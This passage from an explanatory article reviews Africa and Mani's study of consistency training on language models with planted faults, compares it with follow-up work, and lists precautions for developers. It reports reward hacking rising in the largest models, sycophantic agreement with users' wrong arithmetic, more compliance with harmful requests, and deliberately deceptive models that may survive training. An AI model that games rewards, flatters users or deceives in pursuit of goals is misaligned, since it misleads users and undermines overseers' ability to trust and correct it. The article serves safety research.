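The results for reward hacking also reversed in the largest models. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani hypothesize that larger models may cheat more coherently, which would fit their explanation. The reversal itself needs confirmation, since there was only one repetition per model and method.

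### Why did other studies find less sycophancy?

BCT and ACT made ordinary Gemma models less sycophantic in experiments by Irpan and colleagues, but both raised the average rate of sycophancy in experiments by Africa and Mani. The evidence of harm is much stronger for ACT, which raised sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it in 13 of 20, which could easily be chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. An ordinary model usually answers the clean prompt well, so copying that answer helps. If a faulty model's clean answers contain the fault, training copies it to the cued prompts. Irpan and colleagues likewise say that the method strengthens good behaviour a model already has and doesn't teach new good behaviour. Han and colleagues also assume, for their on-policy version, that the model behaves correctly on one prompt of each pair.

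This explanation doesn't fully fit the sycophancy experiment. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no opinion from the user, so even a wrong answer can't be agreement with the user's mistake.

Differences in the training procedure may also have contributed. The cued prompt in that example presents the user's incorrect working and asks "Is this right?", rather than just adding a sentence to the clean prompt. According to the paper's appendix, its version of BCT compares the model's word predictions where the ends of the two prompts overlap, whereas Chua and colleagues trained on complete answers. When the prompts end in different words, this comparison may teach the model little about how to reply. The low MMLU scores also raise the possibility that the models became worse at arithmetic. A model that can't work out the answer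 has no basis for correcting the user.

A model's earlier training also affects the result. Across the five methods that generate targets, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to predict text, but fell by 0.2 points in the version further trained to follow instructions. Most tests that found a benefit from BCT or ACT used models trained to follow instructions.

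The closest follow-up, by Gupta and colleagues in October 2026, used ordinary instruction-tuned models. As a control, they trained each model on its own clean answers without showing it any cues. On Gemma 2 2B, this produced two-thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue, but it made Llama 3.1 8B follow cues more. Further fine-tuning on harmless instructions also increased cue following, even in a model that had received no consistency training. So training on a model's own answers can raise or lower sycophancy without a planted fault, and fine-tuning alone may account for part of the rise that Africa and Mani saw. The follow-up did not replicate Africa and Mani's main experiment, which would require applying the same version of BCT to an ordinary model and a deliberately sycophantic copy of it, and checking the clean answers of both.

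### What precautions can developers take?

Africa and Mani recommend reducing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, for instance with correct examples or human feedback. They also warn against assuming that choosing from more candidates makes training safer. Developers should look for misbehaviour again after training, especially when they change model size.

Testing only for the original fault isn't enough. Africa and Mani also used the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure how far the models complied with harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs, although many of these models had become less likely to show their planted fault. Africa and Mani mostly interpret a higher score as more harmful, but in one passage they interpret it as safer, so this result needs checking. For training against misleading cues, Gupta and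 colleagues advise also testing correct cues and new cue positions, since the usual tests don't show whether a model has stopped using good advice.

Developers can also check the training targets. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) warns that reasoning errors compound when a model repeatedly trains on its own solutions. It proposes keeping a solution only if its reasoning passes an automatic check, because faulty steps can still lead to a correct final answer. Such checks are easier in mathematics than for open-ended advice, where the checker may make the same mistakes as the model.

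Another option is to get better target answers from the model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers a plain request with an added instruction to be honest, then learns to give the same answer under pressure from a user. Training concentrates on prompts where the model had contradicted its established belief, but never uses those contradictory answers as targets. This can help a model that contradicts a correct belief under pressure, but it can't correct a wrong one.

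Africa and Mani's results may not apply to ordinary models, because they planted the faults and tested sycophancy on only one kind of arithmetic problem. They also used GPT-4o to judge both sycophancy and emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment still fell when they changed the judge's cutoff, but this doesn't show that the judge's ratings were correct.

The two researchers didn't test models that deliberately deceive people in pursuit of a goal. They expect such deception to be coherent and therefore likely to survive consistency training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where both work, thinks consistency training might be useful for tasks where correct answers are hard to obtain, such as advising on experiment design. It lists as an open question whether such training could remove existing misalignment, and says researchers should ideally be able to identify in advance which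 methods might cause misalignment.
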